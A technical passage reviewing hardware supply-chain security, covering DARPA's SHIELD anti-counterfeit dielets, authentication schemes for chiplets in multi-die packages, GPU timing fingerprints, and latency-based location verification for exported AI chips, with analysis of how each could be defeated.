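In January 2019, Route Fifty still described one cent as the project's target price. In the AFCEA article, Leef said that a dielet "costs less than one penny", compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. He didn't say how many dielets this price assumed. Northrop Grumman planned to deliver 1,000 in the second phase, about 0.03% of what one wafer could hold, so his figure was probably a projection for mass production.

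The one-cent figure for the dielet also excludes the cost of installing it. SRI needed a package with a well, although its presentation also mentions gluing the dielet to the surface. In its proposed business model, chipmakers would send their products to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and return the products or forward them to a distributor. For a chip that sells for 20 cents, the extra handling could easily cost more than the dielet.

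### How an unpowered sensor records tampering

A dielet has no power while its host is in a warehouse, so it can't monitor anything or write to its memory. Its sensors have to undergo a lasting physical change that the dielet can measure the next time a probe powers it.

Sandia National Laboratories was developing a heat sensor for Northrop Grumman's dielet, using a thin film whose electrical resistance changes at high temperatures. The sensor was meant to detect exposure to at least 220 °C, which a part is likely to reach when someone solders it to a board or removes it. A loose part sold as new that shows this change has probably been used before. SHIELD could therefore catch recycled chips, which an ordinary fingerprint check would accept.

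The sensor's result is harder to interpret once a part is on a board, because legitimate soldering also heats the part. RFID Journal mentions that the sensor might show how many times the part had reached 220 °C. If it can't, one normal soldering would use up the sensor, leaving it unable to show a later removal. Traditional tin-lead solder melts at 183 °C, so a careful recycler might also remove a part without reaching 220 °C.

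Light should reach a dielet in an opaque package only if someone opens the package. A counterfeiter could try working in the dark or under light that the sensor doesn't detect. Leef said the dielet would also detect X-rays, but factories routinely X-ray boards to inspect solder joints. The server would need a way to distinguish legitimate exposures, or it would raise many false alarms.

Removal is the most important event to detect. DARPA wanted the dielet to be too fragile to remove from its package intact. Leef said an attempt would either destroy the dielet or trigger its sensors. Both teams' dielets were thicker than the planned 10 micrometers reported by Scientific American, which may have made them easier to handle but less fragile. A published test would need to report how many dielets still worked after a skilled person tried to remove them, and how many of those had untriggered sensors.

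### Testing a stolen dielet in private

Counterfeiters who can remove some dielets intact may not know which sensors they have set off. In *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, Jin and van Dijk (2019) found that the example protocol in DARPA's call for proposals would let such counterfeiters find out. The lecture slides *RSA Background and Timing Attack* (van Dijk, Haider and colleagues, 2017) explain the attack.

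In DARPA's example, the dielet's response to a challenge C is

R = Enc(C) | Enc(S)

where S is the sensor status, Enc is encryption with the dielet's key, and the bar means that one part follows the other. The encryption is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

In what Jin and van Dijk call a try-and-check attack, the counterfeiter sends a challenge to a genuine part and records the response, then moves the dielet to a fake part and sends the same challenge. If the response is the same, the sensors haven't changed and the fake will pass. If it is different, the counterfeiter throws the dielet away. The attack works without the key, and the server does not detect it.

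Suppose one transplant in ten leaves the sensors unchanged. A counterfeiter who wants to sell 100 fakes must attempt about 1,000 transplants. If the counterfeiter can test the chips privately, buyers see only the 100 that pass. Otherwise, all 1,000 would go on sale, and about 900 could raise an alarm, which would quickly expose the seller.

Jin and van Dijk's fix makes every response different. The dielet keeps a counter that never repeats a value and combines it with the challenge:

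R = Enc(C, counter) ⊕ (S, 0…0)

The server performs the same encryption and XORs the result with the response, which leaves the sensor status followed by zeros. If any of those trailing bits is not zero, the response didn't come from that dielet. A counterfeiter can no longer learn anything by comparing two responses, because they differ even when the sensors haven't changed. The only remaining way to test a transplant is to query the server, which records failures.

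The new protocol also uses one encryption instead of two and sends 258 bits instead of 448, which saves power. The extra circuits for this protocol and for setting up the dielets take up about 4% of each dielet, a square roughly 20 micrometers on a side.

The counter can also reveal queries made without the server's knowledge. If the server last saw a value of 5 and the next response uses 12, someone has queried the dielet six times in between. An honest inspector with a bad internet connection could cause the same gap, so a gap is only a reason for suspicion.

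A dishonest reader can still falsify the sensor status with this formula, because flipping a bit of the response flips the same bit of the status. If the encryption produces 11010110 and the status is 01 for "light detected", the correct response is 10010110. A reader that flips the second bit sends 11010110, and the server decodes the status as 00. DARPA's example protocol had a similar weakness, since a reader could replay an old encrypted sensor report with a new answer. A buyer should use a reader that the seller doesn't control, or the dielet needs to add a check value that covers the sensor status.

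### Stealing the key or the dielets

An attacker who extracts the key doesn't need to move the dielet. The reader supplies the dielet's power, so an attacker with a modified reader can readily measure how power consumption varies during encryption. Jin and van Dijk set a maximum for the counter, which limits how many such measurements anyone can make. In *A Strong Mutual Authentication Protocol for SHIELD*, Ozcanhan and Turksonmez (2020) still considered the improved protocols vulnerable to known side-channel attacks and concluded that SHIELD "has not matured yet". In their alternative, the dielet and the server authenticate each other, but this takes more memory, encryption and energy, all of which are limited on such a small chip.

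The dielet's small size gives little protection once someone has the key. A fake can be wider than 0.1 millimeters as long as it fits in the host's package and responds to the reader. It can also report every time that its sensors haven't been triggered.

Limiting the counter creates another risk, because anyone with a reader could use up a dielet's remaining checks. DARPA would accept an attack that disabled one dielet, but not one that disabled a whole batch. Jin and van Dijk therefore required the reader to read a dielet in a separate step before authenticating it.

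The design also protects against theft between the dielet factory and the company that inserts the dielets, since a thief could put working dielets in counterfeits. Each dielet generates its own key and serial number while still on the wafer, and becomes active only after a two-stage procedure. Millions of dielets can do this in parallel, which should also reduce the programming time. The protection assumes that the factory and the company inserting the dielets are both honest.

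### From the dielet to its host

A correct response shows that the responder has the dielet's key. If nobody has extracted the key, the enrolled dielet must be present. To conclude that the host is also genuine, the buyer needs to know that the dielet was put into a genuine part and has stayed with it.

SRI's proposed supply chain makes the first condition hard to guarantee. If someone swaps a shipment of chips on its way to the SHIELD facility, the staff there may install genuine dielets in counterfeits. Leef described a step in which the server records which part each dielet belongs to, but that record will be wrong if someone misidentifies the part. To prevent this, the facility would have to test the chips first or receive them directly from a trusted factory.

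The second condition depends on where the dielet sits. In SRI's demonstration, it was in the package rather than on the FPGA's die, so a counterfeiter could replace the die and leave the dielet in place, as with a mark on the package surface. That would be easier than moving the dielet, provided the sensors didn't respond to heat or light during the swap. A dielet attached across the edge of the die might break during a swap, but it would also have to withstand the die's normal expansion and contraction.

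Scrapped electronics would be a convenient source of dielets for counterfeiters, because a dielet can keep working after its host component fails. The server records which part number each dielet belongs to, so a counterfeiter needs failed parts of the type being faked. The server could reject dielets from scrapped parts, but only if the last owner reported them.

In its 2014 announcement, DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against six kinds of fraud. Each could still succeed under some conditions.

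| Fraud | What could expose it | How it could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Used part sold as new | The heat sensor shows earlier soldering | The recycler removed it at a low temperature |
| Overproduced part | It has no dielet | The packaging company had spare dielets |
| Test reject sold as good | It has no dielet, or a record of the failure | The dielet went in before testing, and nobody updated the record |
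| Part with a false grade or date | The server's record shows the true details | Someone entered false details at insertion |
| Clone | It has no dielet | It contains a dielet from a scrapped genuine part |
| Covertly repackaged part | The sensors show heat or light | The work didn't set off the sensors |

A missing dielet is suspicious only if every genuine part of that type should have one. For years after a manufacturer adopted SHIELD, distributors would have older genuine stock without dielets. The server would need a record of the production date when dielets became standard, but counterfeiters could print an earlier date on their fakes.

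Enrolling the host's own SRAM fingerprint in the dielet's server record could strengthen the link between the two. An inspector who suspected a swap could then power up the host and check its fingerprint against the record. This would catch a replaced die, but it would make SHIELD much less convenient, and many simple components have no suitable memory.

### What became of SHIELD

Scientific American described SHIELD as a four-year, $50 million program. DARPA's budget shows $16 million for the 2017 fiscal year, $5 million for 2018 and nothing for 2019, because of "program completion". Testing apparently continued after the last new funding, since Route Fifty reported in January 2019 that DARPA was testing two prototype dielets.

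Leef told AFCEA that the teams had proved the concept and reached technology readiness level 6. On the nine-level scale that US agencies use, this means they had demonstrated a prototype in a realistic environment but did not yet have a finished product. DARPA was then looking for organizations to take over the technology. Leef said a large defense contractor was considering SHIELD for tracking parts, and DARPA was working with semiconductor companies so they could license it. He also suggested using it for medicines, rare wines and luxury goods.

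He named no customer, and production had not begun on the schedule RFID Journal reported, which allowed for full-scale deployment in 2019. DARPA's program page now lists SHIELD as complete but does not name a company that makes or uses the dielets. There is good evidence that the prototypes worked, but not that anyone has adopted them.

Leef went on to direct another DARPA program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), which he planned to run for four years from the fall of 2019. AFCEA describes it as building on SHIELD, but doesn't mention reusing the dielets. AISS would develop software that automatically adds security circuits to a chip's design and helps designers weigh protection against cost, speed and power consumption. The circuits would defend against side-channel attacks, reverse engineering and hardware Trojans, as well as supply-chain fraud.

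Bernstein and colleagues had already suggested building the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host chip. A counterfeiter then can't replace the working circuits and keep the original authentication circuit, because both are on the same piece of silicon. But the chipmaker has to include the circuit before production, so this approach can't help with chips that already exist. The presentation also claims that SHIELD circuits can ensure trusted components from an untrusted factory. However, such a circuit, like a fingerprint or a fused key, can't reveal a Trojan that the factory added before enrollment.

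## Checking the chiplets inside one package

A SHIELD dielet can identify a package but not the chip beside it, which matters more when the package holds many chips. Suppose an AI processor combines two compute dies, an input-output die and eight memory stacks, and its only identity is a key in the input-output die. Someone could replace any of the other ten components, and the package would still pass its check. To prevent this, each separately made die, or chiplet, needs its own identity, and the package needs a way to check them all.

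According to *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), one company designs nearly all the chiplets in a current system and another manufactures them, but this is likely to change. Memory can already come from a separate maker. For example, AMD's MI350X accelerator uses Samsung memory (TechInsights, *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis*, 2025). Each stack has 12 memory dies on top of a logic die, so eight stacks would contain 104 dies.

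### Who could substitute a die

The company that assembles the package has the best opportunity for fraud, because it receives dies from every maker and may have rejects and spares. It could fit a used memory stack in place of a new one, or combine surplus dies into extra packages and sell them. Used stacks may be easy to find. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in text reproduced in the forum post *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, alleged that one company shipped memory stacks to China in packages built so that buyers could desolder and reuse the memory.

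The other parties could cheat too. In *SAFE-SiP*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) consider a die maker that probes signals to steal another maker's secret signature. They also consider the risk that the integrator, the company that designs the package and combines the dies, extracts signatures to overproduce chiplets. Some schemes therefore hide each die's signature even from the company that checks it.

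### Where to put the checker

The most direct choice is a chiplet dedicated to security. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Hardware Security Module To Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities In SiP Systems* (2024) describes one with reconfigurable circuits, meant to handle new attacks. But anyone who compromises that chiplet controls every result. Williams and colleagues add that it can monitor only the traffic that reaches it, so a malicious die may be able to bypass it.

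The checks can also go in the interposer, the silicon layer that connects the dies. Ordinary interposers contain only wiring, while active ones also contain logic. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) proposed using an active interposer to enforce security. A trusted factory could make it, because older 65- or 90-nanometer processes are good enough. Its circuits block a die's requests for memory addresses it isn't allowed to use. Williams and colleagues report that in a modeled 64-core processor, checking the messages that keep the cores' data consistent slowed programs by about 4% on average.

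This approach works with unmodified dies, but it limits what a die can do and doesn't show who made it, so a counterfeit that behaves normally would pass. Deric and Holcomb also point out in *Know Time to Die* that an active interposer must be large enough to reach every die, which makes manufacturing defects more of a problem. Williams and colleagues expect few extra defects, because logic fills only 2.68% of their design.

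Designers can also divide the checking among several dies so that no single die decides the result, but every participating die then needs suitable circuits.

### A fingerprint from the wires between dies

The time a signal takes to cross an interposer varies slightly from wire to wire, and these differences can serve as a PUF. Deric and Holcomb measured them on Xilinx FPGAs with several dies on one interposer. One die sends a known pattern, and the receiving die gradually shifts when it samples the signal. If it samples too early, it reads a 0 where the sender sent a 1. The wire's delay is the sampling time at which half of these readings are wrong, about 673 picoseconds on a typical wire.

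They then subtracted the delays of two neighboring wires, which cancels most of the effect of temperature and of differences in the clock signal. They did this for 144 pairs of wires on each of 20 FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. Summed over all the pairs, two readings of the same chip differed by an average of 68 picoseconds and at most 124, while readings of different chips differed by an average of 848 and at least 686.

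The experiment compared complete FPGAs, so it didn't test the effect of replacing one die. But when Deric and Holcomb sent signals the other way along the same wires, the new fingerprint was only weakly related to the original. This suggests that much of the variation is in the transistors at each end of the wires, and a replacement die would have different transistors.

Heat was a bigger problem than noise. Warming a chip by about 25 °C slowed the wires by 3.7% on average, but some slowed twice as much as others. Without correction, hot and cold readings of one chip could differ almost as much as readings of two different chips. Adjusting each wire's reading according to the average slowdown removed most of the error. The chips showed no sign of aging, but the aging test lasted only about three hours and went no higher than 50 °C.

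The fingerprint might also reveal eavesdropping. Deric and Holcomb estimate that the electrical load from a fine probe touching a wire would slow it by about 4%, or 27 picoseconds, which should be easy to detect on that wire. A laser adds no such load, and *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) describes laser probing of the circuits that drive interposer wires.

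In *InterPUF*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) build a delay fingerprint into an interposer with programmable connections. A mesh of small routing tiles links the dies, and a signal races along two routes of equal length, as in an arbiter PUF. Changing the tiles' settings produces a new race. A mesh of 16 by 16 tiles would give 320 to 640 races, of which they expect 60% to 80% to be stable. That would leave 192 to 512 bits, so the low end would fall short of the 256 bits they need. Many of the races also share components, so 256 bits would probably contain less than 256 bits of entropy.

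The interposer hashes the stable bits into a digest, R*, so even one wrong bit would change the result. In simulation, repeated readings agreed on about 98.2% of the bits. If each of the final 256 bits independently had a 1.8% chance of being wrong, the digest would be correct less than 1% of the time. Majority voting and error correction could solve this, but the paper doesn't report how often the digest would match.

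InterPUF can also check for tampering by comparing routes within the same interposer. It speeds up one route step by step until that route wins its race, then records the number of steps. Equal pairs of routes should need similar numbers of steps, so an outlier suggests that someone has added a circuit to one route. This comparison would miss a change that slowed every route equally.

### Checking a die without seeing its secret

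At enrollment, each die combines its identity number and a secret signature from its maker with the interposer's digest:

G = SHA-256(identity | signature | R* | enrollment tag)

The interposer stores G. At each later check, the die must show that it still has the identity and signature that produce G, without disclosing them. InterPUF does this with multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs that they don't show one another. Its method, called a garbled circuit, works as follows:

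1. The interposer writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates. It gives every wire in that circuit two random labels, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1.
2. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels. An AND gate, for example, has four encrypted rows in a random order.
3. It sends these tables to the die, with the labels for its own inputs, G and R*. The die can't tell which label means 0.
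4. The die obtains the labels for its own inputs through oblivious transfer. In this procedure the interposer offers both labels for each bit, the die receives only the one it needs, and the interposer doesn't learn which.
5. The die works through the circuit. Its labels open only one row per gate, and each row gives the label for the next step.
6. The die returns the final labels, and the interposer translates them into a yes or no and a token that is valid only for that session.

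This protects the signature only if the interposer prepares the right circuit. A tampered interposer could prepare one that outputs the signature instead, and the die could not detect this. The paper rules out this case by assuming that the parties follow the protocol, although it also lists tampering with the interposer as a threat. Stronger protocols can detect an incorrect circuit, but they require more computation and data.

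The tables for one check total 0.6 to 1.0 megabytes and take 5 to 30 microseconds to cross the package. The "tens of nanoseconds" quoted in the paper's abstract covers only the race and the hash. Checking 32 dies one after another would still take less than a millisecond.

### One checker, several checkers or a public key

The same three researchers had earlier proposed two other schemes. In SAFE-SiP, each die garbles and hashes its signature, and one trusted die compares the result with a reference based on the signature its maker supplied. SAFE-SiP relies on fresh random labels to stop an attacker from replaying an old answer. But at later startups it compares each new hash with a stored one, and these can match only if the labels stay the same. The paper doesn't explain how the scheme can meet both requirements.

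*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) removes the single checker and replaces garbling with hashing. Several of the integrator's own dies first check one another, and then a set number of them must agree before the system accepts an outside die. If a die fails the check, other checkers try again over different wires, which helps distinguish a fake die from a bad connection.

*PQC-HI* (Ul Islam Sami, Zamiri Azar and colleagues, 2024) uses post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. A die that signs with a private key doesn't need multi-party computation, but the circuits are much larger. In AuthenTree's comparison, PQC-HI uses 76,999 lookup tables for its signature and key-exchange methods together, while AuthenTree uses 1,740.

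| Scheme | Added area | Added power | Time per check | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-SiP | 1.2–7.9% per die | 2–34% per die | 96–192 clock cycles | Computer synthesis of a 14-nanometer design |
| AuthenTree | 0.5–2.0% per die | 0.1–1.8% per die | 96 clock cycles for the hash | 14-nanometer synthesis and FPGA design tools |
| InterPUF | Up to 0.23% for the interposer, plus 0.5–2.0% per die | Up to 0.07% for the interposer, plus 0.1–1.8% per die | 5–30 microseconds | 14-nanometer synthesis, calculation and simulation |
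| PQC-HI | 76,999 lookup tables | No figure | 1–10 milliseconds | FPGA resource counts and times cited in AuthenTree |
| Deric and Holcomb | 0.27% of the FPGA's lookup tables | About 0.1 watts of switching power, estimated | Varies with the number of samples | Fingerprints from fabricated FPGAs, power from design tools |

In synthesis, software turns a design into a list of logic gates and estimates their size, speed and power. The percentage overhead depends heavily on the size of the original die. SAFE-SiP adds about 4.4 milliwatts, which is 34% of a tiny processor's power but 2% of a larger one's, and would be trivial in an AI accelerator.

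InterPUF probably underestimates its overhead. Its area figures for each die match AuthenTree's figures for a hash core almost exactly, so they seem to leave out the circuits for garbling and oblivious transfer. The interposer figures also assume a 14-nanometer process, while active interposers are usually made with older processes, which produce larger, slower circuits.

The test of InterPUF against modeling attacks was also weak. In a simulation of five chips, a standard model trained on 8,000 challenge-response pairs correctly predicted 46.7% of new responses. But the simulated design combines at least four arbiter chains, and Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000 pairs to model four, so 8,000 may have been too few. A better reason to expect the design to resist modeling is that it hides the raw responses behind a hash.

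### Enrollment and independent checkers

InterPUF assumes honest enrollment, but enrollment takes place at the company that assembles and tests the package. If that company swaps a die before enrollment, the replacement can supply an invented identity and signature. The interposer stores only their hash, which doesn't show whether a real maker issued them, so the fake will pass every later check. A certificate from the die's maker would help, as long as someone verifies it before the interposer accepts G. SAFE-SiP handles this better because the maker supplies the reference signature in advance.

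AuthenTree needs enough uncompromised checking dies. With five checkers and a threshold of three, an attacker who controls three can approve a counterfeit or refuse to approve a genuine die. The five also need to be independent. If they share a design and a factory, one hardware Trojan could compromise them all, and adding more copies wouldn't help. None of the three schemes checks for Trojans inside the dies it authenticates.

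Die makers also have to include the circuits, and some signs suggest that they will. Secure-IC says its security circuits protect an Arm-based system chiplet from Cadence, and Synopsys' *Chiplet Security* offers SRAM fingerprints for chiplets with no permanent memory to hold a key. Pell reports in *Security IP for die-to-die communication between chiplets* that one supplier says a US defense packaging program and Lockheed Martin use its authentication circuit. These are all suppliers' claims about their own products, and none covers memory stacks.

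### A memory stack without a security circuit

If a memory stack has no key or fingerprint circuit, the other dies can test whether it stores data correctly, but not whether it is new, genuine or the one its maker shipped. Cadence describes a test port on these stacks for checking connections, repairing them and reading the temperature. A separate Cadence list of the port's functions includes a device ID but no cryptographic check. Someone could copy that ID like any serial number. *GATE-SiP* (2024) also warns that a malicious chiplet could block or alter test data meant for another, so the ID reading could be false.

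The processor might be able to recognize a stack by its signal delays, because the stack already sends data across the interposer. Deric and Holcomb tested this method only between FPGA dies. Even if it worked for a stack, it would show only that the stack had stayed in place since enrollment.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes how one die can check a neighboring die through the power supply that all the dies share. The checking die switches small circuits on and off at chosen frequencies to disturb the supply, and its own sensors measure the resulting voltage changes. These changes depend on the electrical properties of everything connected to the supply, so an altered neighbor should change the readings. The check needs no circuit in the neighboring die and no signal from it.

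They tested it on a fabricated FPGA with three logic dies and built-in memory. The sensors detected a Trojan in the neighboring die, a different layout two dies away, and a change from 129 to 133 interposer wires in use. They made each change by reconfiguring the same FPGA, not by replacing silicon. They didn't test changes to the memory stack. The method also needs a trusted earlier measurement, and a changed reading could come from heat or aging instead of a swap.

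A security circuit in the stack would most likely go in the logic die at the bottom. It could prove that die's identity, but the 12 memory dies above it could still be rejects or used parts. For the memory dies, the buyer would have to rely on the memory maker's records and on whoever handled the stack before assembly.

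## Recognizing individual GPUs by their timing

The chiplet schemes need circuits that can't be added to AI accelerators already in data centers, but software can look for differences between those chips. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models, contains many nominally identical cores. As with ring oscillators, some are slightly faster than others, so a program can produce a fingerprint by comparing their timing. In small tests, such programs distinguish GPUs of the same model very well. It is much less clear whether they could identify one accelerator among a million, or help to prove which country it is in.

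### A fingerprint from a web page

The technique began as a threat to privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes how a website could recognize a visitor's computer by its GPU, even among computers with the same hardware and software. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues extended the study in *DrawnApart* (2026).

The web page tells the GPU to draw several points at once, each on a different core. One core gets a slow calculation and the others get trivial ones, so the total drawing time depends mostly on that core. The page repeats this with other cores, and the list of times is the fingerprint. The method relies on the GPU assigning points to cores in a predictable order. The researchers didn't try to find out what physically causes the timing differences.

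Researchers tested 88 devices in groups of the same type. With ten computers that had Nvidia GTX 1650 GPUs, a classifier identified the right computer 95.8% of the time using the GPU's own timer, but 70% of the time using the main processor's. With 23 computers that had an older Intel GPU, the best accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Restarts reduced accuracy more. On another group of ten computers, it fell from 93% in the main test to 50.3% after a restart. Some devices' fingerprints stayed stable, while others changed considerably. Accuracy also fell, from about 90% to about 60%, when a classifier trained on one major version of the Chrome browser was tested on the next. Training on both versions restored the accuracy.

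The team also collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. After 130 days, a device on average still resembled its own first reading much more than it resembled other devices. But when the researchers stored ten readings of each device and matched a new reading to the closest stored one, they identified the right device only 9.2% of the time. That rate is far better than guessing and useful to an advertiser who has other clues, but much too low for authentication.

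Later versions replaced the timer with a race between threads, which are parallel copies of a small program. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) ran 256 threads that competed for a lock only one could hold at a time, and used the order in which they got it as the fingerprint. On six computers with GTX 1650 GPUs, this was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and, in Chrome, 1.5 times as accurate.

### A counter race on 24 H200s

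*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) used a similar race to increment a shared counter. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) adapted the race to the H200, an Nvidia AI accelerator with 132 cores.

In each round, one thread on each core reads the counter and adds 1 to it. The GPU lets only one thread do this at a time, so the first reads 0, the second reads 1, and so on. The numbers that all the cores read over many rounds make up the fingerprint.

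A server can change the race by sending a different seed, a number that determines which thread takes part on each core and how long it waits before it tries. Both vary from round to round. The seed therefore serves as the challenge and the fingerprint as the response. In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences between corresponding numbers. If three cores read 5, 3 and 4 at enrollment and 5, 4 and 3 later, the distance is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A GPU whose cores read 3, 5 and 4 would be at a distance of 4.

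They rented 24 H200s on the cloud marketplace Vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. They used eight runs from each set of ten for enrollment and the other two as later checks, then averaged the results over the possible splits. The closest enrolled fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of checks, or about six mistakes in 480. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100%.

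The reported 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are 97.3% to 99.5% for one run and 98.5% to 100% for two. But these intervals come from repeated runs on the same 24 GPUs, so they don't show how accurate the method would be with more chips.

The test was also easier than real verification. It matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 known GPUs, so it would have matched even an unknown GPU to one of them. A real verifier would need to set a maximum distance for a match, and a strict limit would reject some genuine GPUs because two runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot.

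The GPUs were also in rented servers, which may have differed in temperature or software. To show that the fingerprint comes entirely from the chip, someone would have to move a GPU to another server and measure it again.

### Maps of memory delay

Another method measures how long each core takes to fetch data from a cache, a fast memory that all the cores share. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports that the delay on one L40 data-center GPU ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the core and the part of the cache. A second L40 had almost the same average delay (277.8 cycles, compared with 277.5 for the first), but its pattern across the cores was different enough for a classifier to tell the two cards apart every time.

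A test of only two cards is weak evidence that every L40 has a unique pattern. The cards also ran different versions of the driver, the software that controls the GPU, so the test can't fully separate the driver's effect from the chip's.

Timing probably also differs between cards because the factory switches off different cores on different cards. The full design has 144 cores, but an L40 uses only 142. If the disabled pair explained the whole difference, there would be at most 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 patterns, and a million cards would average about 97 per pattern. Random manufacturing differences probably add to this, but the study doesn't measure how much.

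The map of average delays stayed the same after an hour at full load, although finer details changed. A classifier trained to recognize individual cores on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time when the card was busy. Training it on a busy card raised its accuracy to 91.4%. A verifier may therefore need to enroll a GPU under the load it will have during checks.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) kept an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. Every map correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher, and a typical core's delay varied by only 0.09 cycles. This is good evidence that a heavy workload doesn't distort the map, but six hours at about 62 °C is far too short to show the effects of aging.

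They also measured delays to main memory, which reveal the chip's design. On a V100, from Nvidia's Volta generation, the cores form no distinct groups. An H200, from the Hopper generation, has two groups of 66 cores, and reaching the other group's half of the memory takes 31 cycles longer. The newer Blackwell B200 has two dies with 74 active cores each, and crossing between them adds 30 cycles. A customer who pays for a B200 could use these delays to detect that a provider has supplied an older chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes another check that uses small rounding differences in calculations to identify the GPU's model, but not the individual chip.

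Alpay and Alpay's evidence for identifying individual chips is much weaker. Their classifier was 100% accurate, but it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with 170 and 188 cores, so counting the cores would have been enough. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that such methods can separate GPUs of the same model.

### Locating a chip by how fast it replies

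Governments that restrict exports of AI accelerators want to know where the chips go after they are sold, and some US lawmakers want to require location checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors timing the chip's replies. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key.

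Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers. The owner can't make a reply travel faster than light but can delay it, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version, which should appear first on Blackwell chips. The method can't track a chip in transit because the chip must be installed and online.

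Accuracy depends on having landmarks close by. For one GPU that was supposedly in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay's measurements to 30 landmarks couldn't rule out Reykjavik. For the B200, they used 169 measuring points around the world. The fastest round trip to any of them took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 kilometers of that point. But these measurements timed the server's network connection, so they don't show that the GPU was there.

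An attacker can exploit that gap in two main ways. One is to leave a decoy near the landmark that answers in the chip's place. If the attacker has extracted the chip's signing key, any small computer can serve as the decoy while the real accelerator runs in another country. Tee and Happel point out that the Nvidia system that holds these keys isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

They therefore propose replacing the key with a fingerprint. Before selling a GPU, the maker would run the counter race on it with many random seeds and store the results. The server would later send one of those seeds and check both the fingerprint and the time it took to arrive. Because the GPU would no longer hold a key, nobody could steal one for a decoy to use.

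As with a strong PUF's challenges, the server can use each seed only once. A fixed map of memory delays has no seed, so an attacker can record it before moving the GPU and send the copy whenever the server requests it. Using a new seed for every check makes enrollment slow. One check a day for five years would take about 1,826 seeds, and running each seed eight times, at 2.9 seconds per run, would occupy a GPU for nearly 12 hours.

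The other attack is a relay, in which a device near the landmark forwards the server's challenge to the real chip and sends back the chip's genuine answer. Only the extra delay can reveal a relay, because the real chip supplies the right fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint prevents this attack because the device in the middle can't reproduce it, but the device only has to forward the chip's answer.

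That delay may be hard to notice because ordinary internet traffic takes detours. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 kilometers instead of 7,500. If the verifier allows time for such detours, an attacker with a private fiber line can hide the delay within that allowance. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

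### Twenty-four GPUs and a population of a million

Even if the verifier could tell all 24 GPUs apart, many pairs in the whole population could still be similar enough for one GPU to serve as a decoy for the other. The 24 GPUs form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. With no confusable pairs among them, the share in the population could still be as high as 1.1%, at 95% confidence. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but each GPU appears in 23 of them, so the real uncertainty is greater.

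If the rate were 1%, each chip in a population of a million would have about 10,000 lookalikes. If a smuggler kept 69 H200s at an approved site, about half of the smuggled chips would have at least one lookalike among them. Each check takes only a few seconds, so these 69 could stand in for thousands of chips. The smuggler could find the matches by comparing fingerprints before moving any chips.

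Two GPUs with similar timing would probably produce similar fingerprints with many seeds, which would limit how much checking several seeds reduces false matches. If matches on different seeds were independent, checking three seeds would cut a 1% false-match rate to one in a million. A test with two seeds can't show how strongly the matches are correlated.

To show directly that the confusion rate is at most one in a million, researchers would need to compare about 3 million pairs of GPUs without confusing any. That would take about 2,450 GPUs, roughly a hundred times as many as Tee and Happel tested. Even at that rate, each chip in a population of a million would have about one other chip it could be confused with.

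### How much distance fits into 2.9 seconds

A slow response makes a relay easier to hide. The verifier has to wait at least as long as the slowest reply it expects from an honest chip, so an attacker whose chip answers sooner can spend the difference on distance. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the length of fiber that a relay can hide as

d = v × (T − T_min) / 2

where v is the speed of light in fiber, T is the longest time the verifier accepts and T_min is the fastest honest reply. Each millisecond of slack hides about 100 kilometers.

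Each of Tee and Happel's runs takes about 2.9 seconds, so even a small percentage of slack is a long time for a signal.

| Slack, as a share of the run | Time | Length of fiber it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.29 milliseconds | 29 km |
| 0.1% | 2.9 milliseconds | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 milliseconds | 2,900 km |
| 7% | 203 milliseconds | 20,300 km |

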